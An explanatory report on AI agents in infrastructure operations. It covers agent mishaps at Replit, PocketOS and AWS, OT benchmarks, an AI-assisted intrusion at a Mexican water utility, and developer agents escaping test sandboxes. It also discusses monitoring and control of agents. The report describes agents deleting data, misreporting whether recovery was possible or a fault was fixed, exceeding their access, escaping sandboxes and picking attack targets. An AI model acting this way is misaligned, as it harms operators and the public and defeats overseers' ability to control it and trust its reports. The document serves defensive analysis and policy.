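Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The four incidents largely support this, since an ordinary control would probably have prevented each one: an ownership check on cancellations, a separate test database, a token that could not delete storage, or a second engineer's approval. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, made a similar point about the gym, telling Information Age that AI "didn't create that vulnerability" but found it faster than a person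 would. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, doesn't depend on any theory of how language models behave.

Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error at AWS, but replied that no person did. One outage cannot show that engineers make such errors less often, and people also delete databases. A fair comparison would need the rates of destructive mistakes by agents and by engineers with the same access, which none of these accounts provides.

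The comparison with a script is less convincing, because a script performs steps that somebody wrote and that a colleague can read before it runs. Nobody at PocketOS wrote an instruction to search other files for a token and use it to delete a storage volume, so reviewers could have read the agent's task and found nothing dangerous.

Agents may also trigger old weaknesses more often because they do more work. Suppose an engineer and an agent each make a destructive mistake once in 100,000 actions. An engineer who takes 2,000 actions a year would make one such mistake every 50 years on average, while an agent that takes 100,000 would make one every year. A weakness that a company could tolerate when only people used the system therefore becomes urgent to fix.

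Access controls also do little to prevent some other failures. The uptime agent needs authority over updates to do its job, and it uses that authority to disable them. The repair agent needs permission to close work orders, and it closes the wrong ones. In the Replit case, separate databases would have saved the records, but no restriction on database access would have stopped the agent from telling Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

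## What changes when an agent can reach physical equipment

Jason Lemkin recovered his deleted records because Replit still had an earlier version of them. Restoring an earlier version cannot reverse physical harm. If an agent opens the wrong valve at a water company, staff can close it, but they cannot put the spilled water back or undo an injury. An agent can cause this kind of harm even without access to the operational technology (OT) network.

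### Why mistakes in OT are harder to correct

A physical process keeps changing between an agent's commands, whereas a database stays as it is until the next command arrives. A wrong set point therefore does more harm the longer it stands, and the right correction can come too late.

Sending a command also doesn't guarantee its effect. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a controller that commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then commands a lift to rise. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without the part. Both commands are correct and in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything. An agent would make the same mistake with a stuck valve if it assumed that an accepted command had been carried out.

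OT's priorities also change which precautions are safe. A level 4 security agent that wrongly disconnects an office computer probably does little harm. If it disconnects a computer that shows control-room staff the state of the pumps, they can no longer monitor the plant while they run it.

The equipment's age is another problem. Engineers rarely update controllers, and CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate note that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing capacity. To connect an agent to it, an operator may need extra software in between, which can fail or give an intruder a way in.

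### How an agent in the office network can affect equipment

The simplest way for an agent to affect physical equipment is through false data. Suppose the water company's agent, at level 2, prepares the next day's pumping schedule and leaves one district out of the demand figures. A planner approves the schedule and the pumps follow it. Everything after the agent works as designed, but the reservoir is too low by morning.

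A level 3 agent can take equipment out of service through the maintenance records. If it opens a work order for pump 12 when the fault is in pump 21, the crew shuts down a healthy pump and leaves the failing one running. When pump 21 breaks down, the station may have no pump left. Work orders can also list which pipes or cables to isolate before work starts, so a wrong entry could endanger the crew.

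At level 4, the agent might change a firewall rule to solve a minor problem, such as a supplier's program that can't reach the historian, the database of past readings. To fix this, the agent might allow traffic from the office network to a whole range of addresses that includes several controllers. The change does no harm that day, but an intruder who steals an office password a month later could reach those controllers by a path that the firewall used to block. Mistakenly removing a rule that lets readings reach the control room would have an effect at once.

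Even a level 1 agent can contribute to physical harm if its document collection leaks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say network diagrams, equipment lists and control-logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers. They also warn that an intruder could use centralised operating data to plan a more targeted attack on the equipment.

Most of these routes pass through a person, who may notice the error, as a crew might if pump 12 sounds normal. But the firewall change needs nobody's help, and staff have less reason to question a record that looks routine. None of the accidents at Replit, PocketOS or AWS reached industrial equipment, so the case for these routes is based on how operators work, not on recorded incidents involving agents.

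### A tank that fills in an hour

Suppose a wrong set point keeps an inlet pump running. The tank has 180 cubic metres of spare volume, and water enters 50 litres a second faster than it leaves. Fifty litres is 0.05 cubic metres, so the time to overflow is:

180 ÷ 0.05 = 3,600 seconds, or 60 minutes

Detection, decision and physical response must together take less than an hour. Part of that hour passes before an alarm sounds, and how much depends on the threshold the engineer sets.

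| Spare volume when the alarm sounds | Time left at 50 litres a second | Time left at 100 litres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 120 cubic metres | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60 cubic metres | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 cubic metres | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Suppose the alarm takes one minute to reach the control room, staff take five minutes to notice it and ten to find the cause, the stop command takes one minute, and the valve takes three to close. The full response then takes 20 minutes. An alarm that sounds with 60 cubic metres of space left leaves no margin, while one that sounds with 120 left leaves 20 minutes to spare. If the remote command fails and somebody has to drive for half an hour to close the valve by hand, the response takes 50 minutes, and about 30 cubic metres of water spills even with the earlier alarm.

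A process this slow leaves time for a person to approve an agent's proposals, but the timing depends on the alarm. If the company also uses an agent to sort alarms, and that agent dismisses this one as a sensor fault, the response may not begin until somebody sees water on the ground.

### Hard limits and independent safety systems

An engineer can program a tank's controller to accept only level settings between, say, one and four metres. The controller then rejects a request for six metres, whether it comes from an agent, an intruder or a tired employee. This hard limit doesn't depend on how well the language model behaves.

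A safety instrumented system protects equipment independently of the ordinary controller, using its own sensors and logic. Its automatic responses are called interlocks. In the tank, a float switch could shut off the inlet when 10 cubic metres of space remain, which would take 200 seconds to fill at 50 litres a second. If the flow takes 60 seconds to stop, at most another 3 cubic metres enter, and the tank doesn't overflow.

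*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language-model agents in a simulated chemical plant with 11 such interlocks. Commands in the plant follow a fixed order of authority. The ordinary controllers calculate commands, and the agent can change the controllers' targets or start spare equipment. An active interlock overrides both the controllers and the agent, and the equipment then carries out the resulting command as far as it physically can. The agent cannot change the interlocks' thresholds or switch them off.

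This protection does not stop every harmful command. In one scenario, a drum that stores condensed liquid began to leak ten minutes into the run. An agent whose proposals nobody checked lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drew more liquid out of a drum that was already losing it. The command was within the permitted range, so no limit rejected it. The interlock stopped the plant at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened. Although the interlock worked, the agent had removed more than half the time available to fix the leak.

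Interlocks also depend on equipment that may be broken. In the same simulation, an interlock can signal a vent to open fully when a fault prevents the vent from releasing enough gas. The simulated interlocks read the true state of the plant, but real ones rely on sensors, which can also be wrong.

An interlock covers only the hazards that an engineer anticipated. The tank's float switch does nothing about water that has stood too long or received too little disinfectant. Interlocks also often work by stopping the process, and six of the 11 in the simulated plant shut it down. A shutdown is usually a good outcome at a chemical plant, but at a waterworks or power station it may be the loss of service that the operator is trying to avoid.

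### Tests in a simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran four language models through 20 scenarios with one to three faults, such as failed pumps and a loss of cooling. With no intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20. The agents could change targets, reduce production or start a spare pump. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop under five kinds of check. GPT-5 nano appears twice because it also ran in a setup that let it decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted.

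| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format and range only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

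Most of the reduction in stops came from having an agent act at all. Vyas and Mercangöz stress that three of the models had only five to eight stops when the agent's actions were checked, but the same models had seven each without the checks. The checks mattered more when the agent intervened repeatedly or the model was weak. In both cases, having a model review its own proposals worsened the results.

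In a separate test, the fixed rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals that Vyas and Mercangöz had designed to be unacceptable. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a 2026 paper on a similar process, contrasts two designs. In one, fixed priorities settle every conflict between limits, whatever the model produces. In the other, software first tries each proposed set point in a simulated copy of the plant. Fixed rules need no plant model but catch only the problems their writers anticipated. A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences if it matches the plant, and the one Vyas and Mercangöz used matched it exactly.

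Three features of the experiment limit what an operator can conclude from it:

- The comparison with "no agent" had no human operator responding to the faults either, so the results don't show that agents do better than staff.
- All four models were small, and each combination ran only once. Larger models might do better, and a difference of one or two stops may be chance.
- The plant's clock stopped while the agent was deciding. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to 405, depending on the model and the check.

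Pausing the clock may have hidden some failures. In the fastest scenario, a pump failure led to a shutdown in just under seven minutes. The slowest combination would have taken nearly that long to make a single decision.

In four scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits. A controlled shutdown may be the best result in those cases, so an agent meant to avoid shutdowns would have to recognise when to allow one.

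### Tests on grids and controller programs

Grid engineers use a power-flow calculation to find the voltages and flows that a given pattern of supply and demand would produce. Sometimes it finds no solution, which can mean the grid could not hold its voltage. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 46 such cases on each of two simulated grids. The agents could make up to ten small changes, such as raising a generator's voltage setting by one step.

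On the smaller grid, which has 89 connection points, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% of the 46 cases when it had to list all its changes in advance, and all of them when it could try each change in the simulator first. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 82.6% to 100%. Splitting the work among three agents roughly doubled the cost for both models without improving their success rates. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 63.0% to 15.2% with three agents, largely because it often failed to return its answer in the required format.

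A perfect score on 46 cases is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 6%. Mansutti and colleagues also selected cases that ten changes could solve, and they didn't require every voltage to end up in the normal range. The agent also relied heavily on the simulator. One tool tested up to 12 possible changes and ranked them, and its instructions told the agent to propose the best. A simple program that always took the top-ranked change might also have done well, but the comparison covered only language models.

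Other grid tests had mixed results. In *GridMind* (2025), every model solved a routine optimisation task on a grid with 118 connection points by calling conventional software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repaired simulated faults in 17 of 39 cases. Its success rate fell from 61.5% on a grid with 14 connection points to 23.1% on one with 57, because it ran out of allowed steps on larger grids. Real transmission grids have thousands of connection points, so this decline matters more than the overall success rate.

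GridDebugAgent's evaluation and the *PowerAgentBench-SS* framework (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) both recalculate the state of the grid after the agent has finished instead of relying on its report. An operator would need to do the same, since an agent can report a fault as fixed when it is still there.

Kim and colleagues tested whether language models can write the programs that run on controllers. They ran each program on simulated machinery, in 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5's programs completed about 84% of the easy cases but 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. On hard tasks that involved moving machinery, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Kim and colleagues counted these violations separately from task completion, because a program can finish its task and still do something dangerous.

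Checking the programs beforehand caught only some of the faults. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% still failed or broke a safety rule. A more elaborate system generated its own tests, but the program and the tests shared a mistake. Both required confirmation that a receiver held a part before the machine released it, but the receiver could get the part only after the release, so the program passed its tests even though it could never finish the job. Engineers can at least run a written program in a simulator before they install it, whereas a live agent chooses its actions as events unfold.

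*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that 88% of the sequences agents generated in a modular production system ran successfully and met their goals. About one in eight failed, which would be a poor rate for unsupervised work. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' attacks on four real controllers and found that they achieved a lasting physical effect in 75 of 240 runs (31%). Many commands that the controllers accepted had no such effect.

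### The four OT principles

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote the December 2025 principles with seven other agencies, including the German and Dutch cyber security authorities. Following them is voluntary. The agencies ask operators to:

1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff in them.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task better than established technology.
3. Assign responsibility for the system, and test it repeatedly.
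4. Keep people in charge, and plan for the system to fail safely.

The agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions is hard to apply. Changing a drum's target level is normally a routine operating decision, but it becomes a safety decision once the drum starts to leak. An operator could follow the advice in good faith and still have an agent making such decisions.

On human oversight, the agencies distinguish AI that recommends actions from AI that directly influences control. Recommendations can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. With direct control, problems can escalate before staff notice, so the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to prompt a person to intervene. They also advise operators to limit active control without a person involved, which is weaker than a ban. How much a person can contribute depends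 on how much time the process allows. The tank allows an hour, but the pump failure in the simulated chemical plant allowed less than seven minutes.

Fail-safe design means the equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control when the AI stops working or its results fall below a set standard. The operator therefore has to keep the older controls working. Staff also need to practise using them and check the AI's results against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound of a machine.

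Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. A forecasting model that learned the normal vibration of old pumps may misjudge new ones. A language-model agent's behavior can also change suddenly if its supplier replaces the underlying model. The agencies recommend setting safe operating bounds for the equipment so that staff can detect either change by its effects.

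The agencies recommend that data flow only one way, out of the OT network, which keeps a compromised agent from becoming a path to the controllers. This also prevents the agent from sending commands, so it can advise on equipment but not operate it. An operator that wants a level 5 agent therefore has to give up one-way data flow, one of its strongest protections.

The agencies recommend testing AI first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic ones that include actual hardware, and only then in production. Most published studies are still at the first stage. The agencies also note that international AI standards mainly address IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards OT requires.

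### The case for agents in control rooms and the case against

The best argument for agents is that they could reduce operators' workload. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovery from unusual faults still depends heavily on plant operators, who have to interpret alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends, then find a safe way to keep the plant running. Even when the remedy is as simple as starting a spare pump, someone first has to work out which pump has failed. An agent could gather the relevant information and suggest an action while staff are still working through the alarms.

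The argument for using agents because of their speed is less straightforward. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US government summit that grid operators analyse only a few of the billions of scenarios they might face, POWER reported. He proposes a model trained on voltages, power and frequency rather than text. An agent might use such a model as a tool, but any gain in speed would come from the model.

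Data centres can change their demand for electricity within tens of milliseconds, faster than control-room operators can respond. According to AZoM, Todd Hay, a researcher at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), gives this as a reason for using automated tools, including AI. Language-model agents would also be too slow. In the grid tests by Mansutti and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 92 seconds per case. Fixed automatic controls are better suited to changes that take milliseconds, while an agent could help with problems that develop over minutes or hours.

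PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services on AI tools that could help grid operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. Its researchers will develop the tools and try them on different scenarios in the laboratory's grid operations centre. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how the grid works, partly to reduce the false statements that language models produce. Hay said they are meant to sort information so that a person can make the decision, which corresponds to level 2. The project is a trial, and the announcement gives no results.

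A project led by Siemens Energy is similarly meant to have software suggest ways of switching grid components to relieve congestion, and human operators would review each suggestion. The project is among 278 that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Nearly all of them are first-phase efforts to test whether an approach works, according to POWER.

Some companies may already have gone further. In the Dragos article *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company, mentions "some early deployments" of agentic AI that makes decisions in settings such as battery, solar and wind farms. He names no site and doesn't say whether the systems use language models or send commands themselves, so the article is only weak evidence that level 5 agents exist.

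Lee opposes rapid adoption for two main reasons. Operators could come to depend on an AI supplier that goes bankrupt or withdraws its product. And as AI makes a plant more complex, engineers will find it harder to work out why something went wrong, which they need to know before they can restart safely. He also thinks many operators already fail to monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it benefits if operators agree.

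Loss of staff skill may be the harder problem. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment by hand. The same staff have to judge the agent's proposals and take over when it fails, so heavy use of the agent could gradually make them less able to supervise it.

Dependence on an agent would also matter most in an emergency. CISA has asked operators to plan for long periods of isolation, during which an agent hosted in a supplier's cloud would be unavailable. The control room would have to manage with its remaining staff and conventional controls.

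## Agents that enter from outside, and the use of agents for defence

An operator that installs no agents of its own may still find someone else's in its network. Attackers use agents to break in, and AI developers' agents have strayed into other organisations' systems during tests. These agents can act faster than security staff can respond, so some specialists want operators to let defensive agents act without waiting for approval. Such defensive agents need some of the broad permissions that the six agencies warn against.

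### CISA's alert of 30 November 2026

Several of the programs that CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks began as legitimate software for penetration testing, in which a company authorises specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. One of them, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026. Its user states an objective in plain language, and its agents turn it into commands and run them with little further input. ARTEX relies on language models from outside providers, so no single AI developer can disable it by closing accounts. Its creator withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*.

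CISA's alert of 30 November followed numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, MeriTalk reported. CISA did not give a count. The alert is good evidence that attackers have used the frameworks against US infrastructure organisations, because CISA dealt with the incidents itself. But an "incident" can be anything from a blocked attempt to a large theft of data, and CISA did not say whether any essential service stopped.

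According to CISA, the frameworks have increased the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, but attackers still use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official, had told an audience in March that attacks "still follow basic steps", CyberScoop reported. The UK's NCSC similarly said in November that the frameworks mostly find easy targets, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

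Old techniques can do more damage when they take less effort. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only routine automated scans. He said agents can examine an ordinary company's forgotten websites and custom software as closely as a skilled person would, so being small or unusual no longer offers much protection.

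Suppose a criminal group has time to examine ten utilities closely each month, and one utility in 20 has a weakness the group can use. On average, it breaks into one every two months. If agents let the group examine 1,000 a month, it breaks into 50 a month with the same techniques. Even if the utilities fix nine in ten of those weaknesses, the group breaks into five a month, ten times its rate without agents.

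### How much the attacks have grown

The FBI published its own warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used the program since at least August against organisations in sectors including energy, healthcare, telecommunications and finance. In some intrusions, they gained privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours from first targeting the organisation. Attackers who targeted South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

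News reports differ on the FBI's other main example, an attack through a cloud backup service run by the IT supplier ConnectWise. The attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, but NDTV Profit wrote that it led to "attempted sign-ins" to them. The second version describes a much smaller event, because an attempted sign-in may fail. Either way, a supplier's weakness could make a utility a target.

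Figures on installations of the software are easier to find than figures on attacks. The intelligence firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these could belong to legitimate testers, and one installation can attack many organisations, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of victims.

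AI-assisted attacks in the UK have increased significantly since September 2026, according to an NCSC statement reported in O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attacks made some services unavailable and breached some systems. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years.

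The NCSC's annual figures cannot confirm the increase, because they cover the year to 31 August. In that year the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote-access service. An operator that secured those routes would be better protected against both human attackers and agents.

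### The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

The most detailed public account of AI use in an attack on an infrastructure operator concerns the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unidentified attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026. The attack was part of a campaign that also compromised 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

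Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned the utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Its account is unusually good evidence of what the AI did because it draws on the attacker's own files, whereas investigators usually have to infer an attacker's methods from traces on the victim's computers.

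The attacker used two commercial models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the software for it, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program using techniques that were already public, and kept revising it as the attacker reported what had worked. Dragos estimates in *AI in the Breach* that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

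The attacker told Claude to gather information about the utility's office network, but did not ask it to look for industrial systems. Claude found a server running a gateway that passes data between the control systems and the office network. It identified the gateway as a possible route to the utility's operational technology and recommended it as a priority target. It then directed two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

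Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the OT environment, accessed any control system or viewed the industrial process. The documented damage was to the office systems. But the gateway's login page relied on a single password, so a weaker one might have let the attacker through to the platform behind it, which can monitor and control industrial equipment.

The most important change was that an attacker needs less prior knowledge. The intruder showed no real understanding of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it within hours of the break-in. A thief who would once have passed over an unfamiliar server can now learn what it does. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* told water utilities that this leaves them less time between a break-in to the office network and a possible effect on operations. More people could also attempt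 such an attack.

Dragos concludes that operators still need firewalls, network separation and patches, but that these are no longer enough without monitoring for intruders inside control networks. The company sells such monitoring. Its own account gives some support to both points, since a password stopped the attack on the gateway, but nothing had stopped the attacker from reaching the login page.

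### How far attackers rely on AI

Dragos says Claude "independently" identified the gateway, but also says the company does not currently see AI carrying out attacks on industrial systems by itself. These statements can both be true, because a person directed the intrusion through prompts and Claude chose the target within a task it had been given. The Monterrey case therefore falls somewhere between a person using AI for advice and an agent working alone.

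Attackers used AI less in another campaign, against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. Five federal agencies warned about it on 19 August 2026. An executive quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* said the attackers used AI to write scripts and disguise them as monitoring tools. An AI-written script is still fixed software when it runs, so the warning is evidence of AI-assisted attacks on operational technology but not of agents inside it.

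Two other cases involved much more autonomy. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed a campaign in which the attacker sent one instruction and the agent then chose targets by itself. Researchers could study it in detail because the agent had accidentally exposed its files, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on government systems in July 2026. Tenable sells security software and has an interest in the threat, though it attributes the confirmation to the ministry.

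| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers, US | Wrote attack scripts | Directed the campaign | Agencies warned of possible disruption |
| Monterrey water utility | Planned, wrote software and picked out the gateway | Set tasks and gave feedback | Office network compromised, no sign of entry to OT |
| Unit 42's case | Chose its own targets | Sent one instruction | Attack files exposed to researchers |
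| Taiwanese government | Mapped 21 connected systems | Little, by Tenable's account | 85 accounts and over 2,564 personnel records compromised in about four days |

In these cases, the attacks that came closest to physical equipment were among the less autonomous ones. This may reflect the small number of cases more than any technical barrier. Attackers who can steal records with an agent may also have no reason to interfere with physical equipment.

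### What the agencies tell operators to do

The techniques are familiar, so most of the advice is too. CISA asks organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, fix high-risk flaws first, separate their networks and use login methods that resist phishing. It also asks them to keep security logs on a separate platform that an intruder cannot alter. Because an agent can try thousands of things in a few minutes, CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity.

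The FBI's November notice focuses more on neglected systems. ARTEX is particularly effective against supplier portals, old services and other software that gets less attention than an organisation's main applications. The FBI therefore advises organisations to list everything they have on the internet, including minor systems, and to look for passwords and keys they have left exposed.

Defenders can also use decoys against agents. The UK's NCSC suggests placing them where no legitimate user would go, so that contact with one gives early warning and wastes the agent's time. Ireland's cyber security centre expects agents to fall for decoys because they currently favour speed over stealth. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in a draft briefing that decoys will have to change as the agent frameworks do. Agents may learn, or be redesigned, to recognise decoys that work now.

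Roth would go further and remove anything an organisation cannot justify keeping, from old accounts to whole services, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism". Unlike detection, it works however fast the attack is, because an agent cannot break into a service that has been removed. Infrastructure operators have less freedom to do this than most companies. A water utility can close an unused customer portal, but a remote pumping station may need its outside connection so that staff can respond to a fault at night.

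Small operators may struggle to follow even the basic advice. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a Midwestern water utility might have one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that several security executives want the US government to pay for monitoring and regional response teams that such utilities can share. Most of these executives work for companies that could profit from more spending. The need is still plausible, since an alert is of little use to a hospital that has no one on duty to read it.

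### AI developers' agents that strayed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal without any attacker directing it. The government learned of the intrusion about 12 weeks later, because OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover it and another 30 days to notify the responsible agency. A rule requiring prompt notice would have shortened only the second period, since OpenAI could not report an intrusion it had not yet discovered.

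The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites. The company paused training of its latest models after disclosing this. Probing a site means looking for a way in, which may not succeed, so this is weaker evidence of harm than the Medicare case. The two cases show that an agent can target government systems even when its developer has no interest in them.

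Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported accidents in which their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations over the summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many researchers at the developers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes. This is speculation, but it is harder to dismiss because the developers did not monitor their tests well enough to know the number.

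These tests often differ from ordinary use. In a notice of 24 July on the escape that reached Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity. An agent that a utility buys with those safeguards in place should be less likely to behave this way. But a utility has no say in how developers configure their tests, so it can't rely on those safeguards if an agent escapes from a test and enters its network.

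An operator may be unable to tell a stray agent from an attacker's agent. Both appear as unexplained requests from outside, and the operator has to treat both as intrusions until it knows more. Unlike a criminal, who will not help afterwards, the developer of a stray agent can stop it, hand over records of what it did and help assess the damage, but only if the developer notices the problem and contacts the operator.

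### The October 2026 guidance on test environments

On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and a standards centre at the US Department of Commerce published guidance for developers on their test environments. Developers call such an environment a sandbox, a closed system in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. The guidance is voluntary. Its main recommendations, as Johnson describes them, are to:

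- build technical controls into each layer of the test system, so that no single failure lets an agent out
- use outside tools to check that an agent does not gain access it should not have
- look for hidden messages between agents and for anything an agent has left behind to use later
- bring in independent auditors
- write a policy for shutting down a model or a test, and have executives decide on pauses and restarts once they know the risks.

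The agencies also warn developers not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Following this advice would change current practice considerably. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to depend almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because the tests produce more data than people can read.

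A person cannot follow thousands of agents at once, but a monitoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors, for example if both are copies of the same model. The technical controls avoid part of the problem, because nobody needs to monitor a network connection that does not exist. People could then concentrate on the few connections that a test requires.

None of the recommendations that Johnson describes sets a deadline for telling the owner of an affected system, which took OpenAI 30 days in the Medicare case. Infrastructure operators also cannot make developers follow the guidance. Its practical benefit to a hospital or utility depends on whether it reduces the number of agents that escape. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, made a similar argument after the summer's incidents, saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough" and that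 developers need to supervise agents as they work.

### Why response time favours automation

Roth told Help Net Security that an alert "can arrive in seconds", but deciding to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". Suppose an attacker's agent needs three hours to gain administrator access, roughly the upper end of the FBI's fastest cases, and an alert sounds after the first hour. The engineer on call takes 30 minutes to respond and another 30 to investigate, then waits an hour for a manager's permission to disconnect the system, by which time the agent has administrator access.

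In Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November, the FBI asks organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. This is the most practical part of the FBI's advice, and it costs little and requires no AI agent. If the company has already authorised the engineer to disconnect the system, the engineer still has an hour to do so.

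Giving engineers advance permission to act doesn't help if the whole attack takes minutes. John Harmon of the security company Elastic cites its finding that attackers used stolen logins an average of eight minutes after the first infection, though this figure isn't specific to AI agents. Even an engineer who is awake and authorised will often need longer than eight minutes. Only software can reliably respond in time, which is why Harmon told MeriTalk that people cannot answer such intrusions with "only human-speed processes".

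The Cloud Security Alliance reached a similar view after a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, some of whose organisations had already been attacked by these frameworks. It lists approval chains that require human sign-off among the hardest remaining gaps and wants business leaders to decide which decisions they can hand to agents. The heads of security know the problem at first hand, but those who have just seen an attack move faster than their staff may give more weight to slow approval than to the mistakes that approval prevented, because those mistakes leave no incident to discuss.

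### The permissions a defensive agent needs

To stop an intruder, an agent needs level 4 access so that it can disable accounts, disconnect computers or block traffic. An intruder who took over the agent, or misled it with text planted in a log, would gain the same powers. Least privilege does little to reduce this danger, because it allows an agent whatever its task requires, and this task requires control over other people's access.

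In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate encourages organisations to use agents for cyber defence, but also recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and the ability to halt an agent or reverse its actions. It says human oversight matters most for certain actions, including those that affect operational systems.

An operator can follow all of this advice when there is time for approval. During a fast attack, it has to choose between acting immediately and waiting for approval, because disconnecting a server is a high-impact action that may be pointless by the time a person approves it. The directorate does not say which defensive actions count as high-impact. The FBI leaves much the same question open in Countershift, where it asks organisations to "defend at machine speed" and also to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools.

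Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers can, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server loses little and can try elsewhere, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused the outage the agent was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore sees the obstacle as organisational rather than technical and expects defence by agents to lag behind attack for some time.

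### What a mistaken response would cost

The case for automatic action depends heavily on which action it is. Suppose an operator's defensive agent examines 1,000 suspicious events a day and acts wrongly on one in 10,000. Over a year, the number of mistaken responses is:

1,000 × 365 × 0.0001 = 36.5

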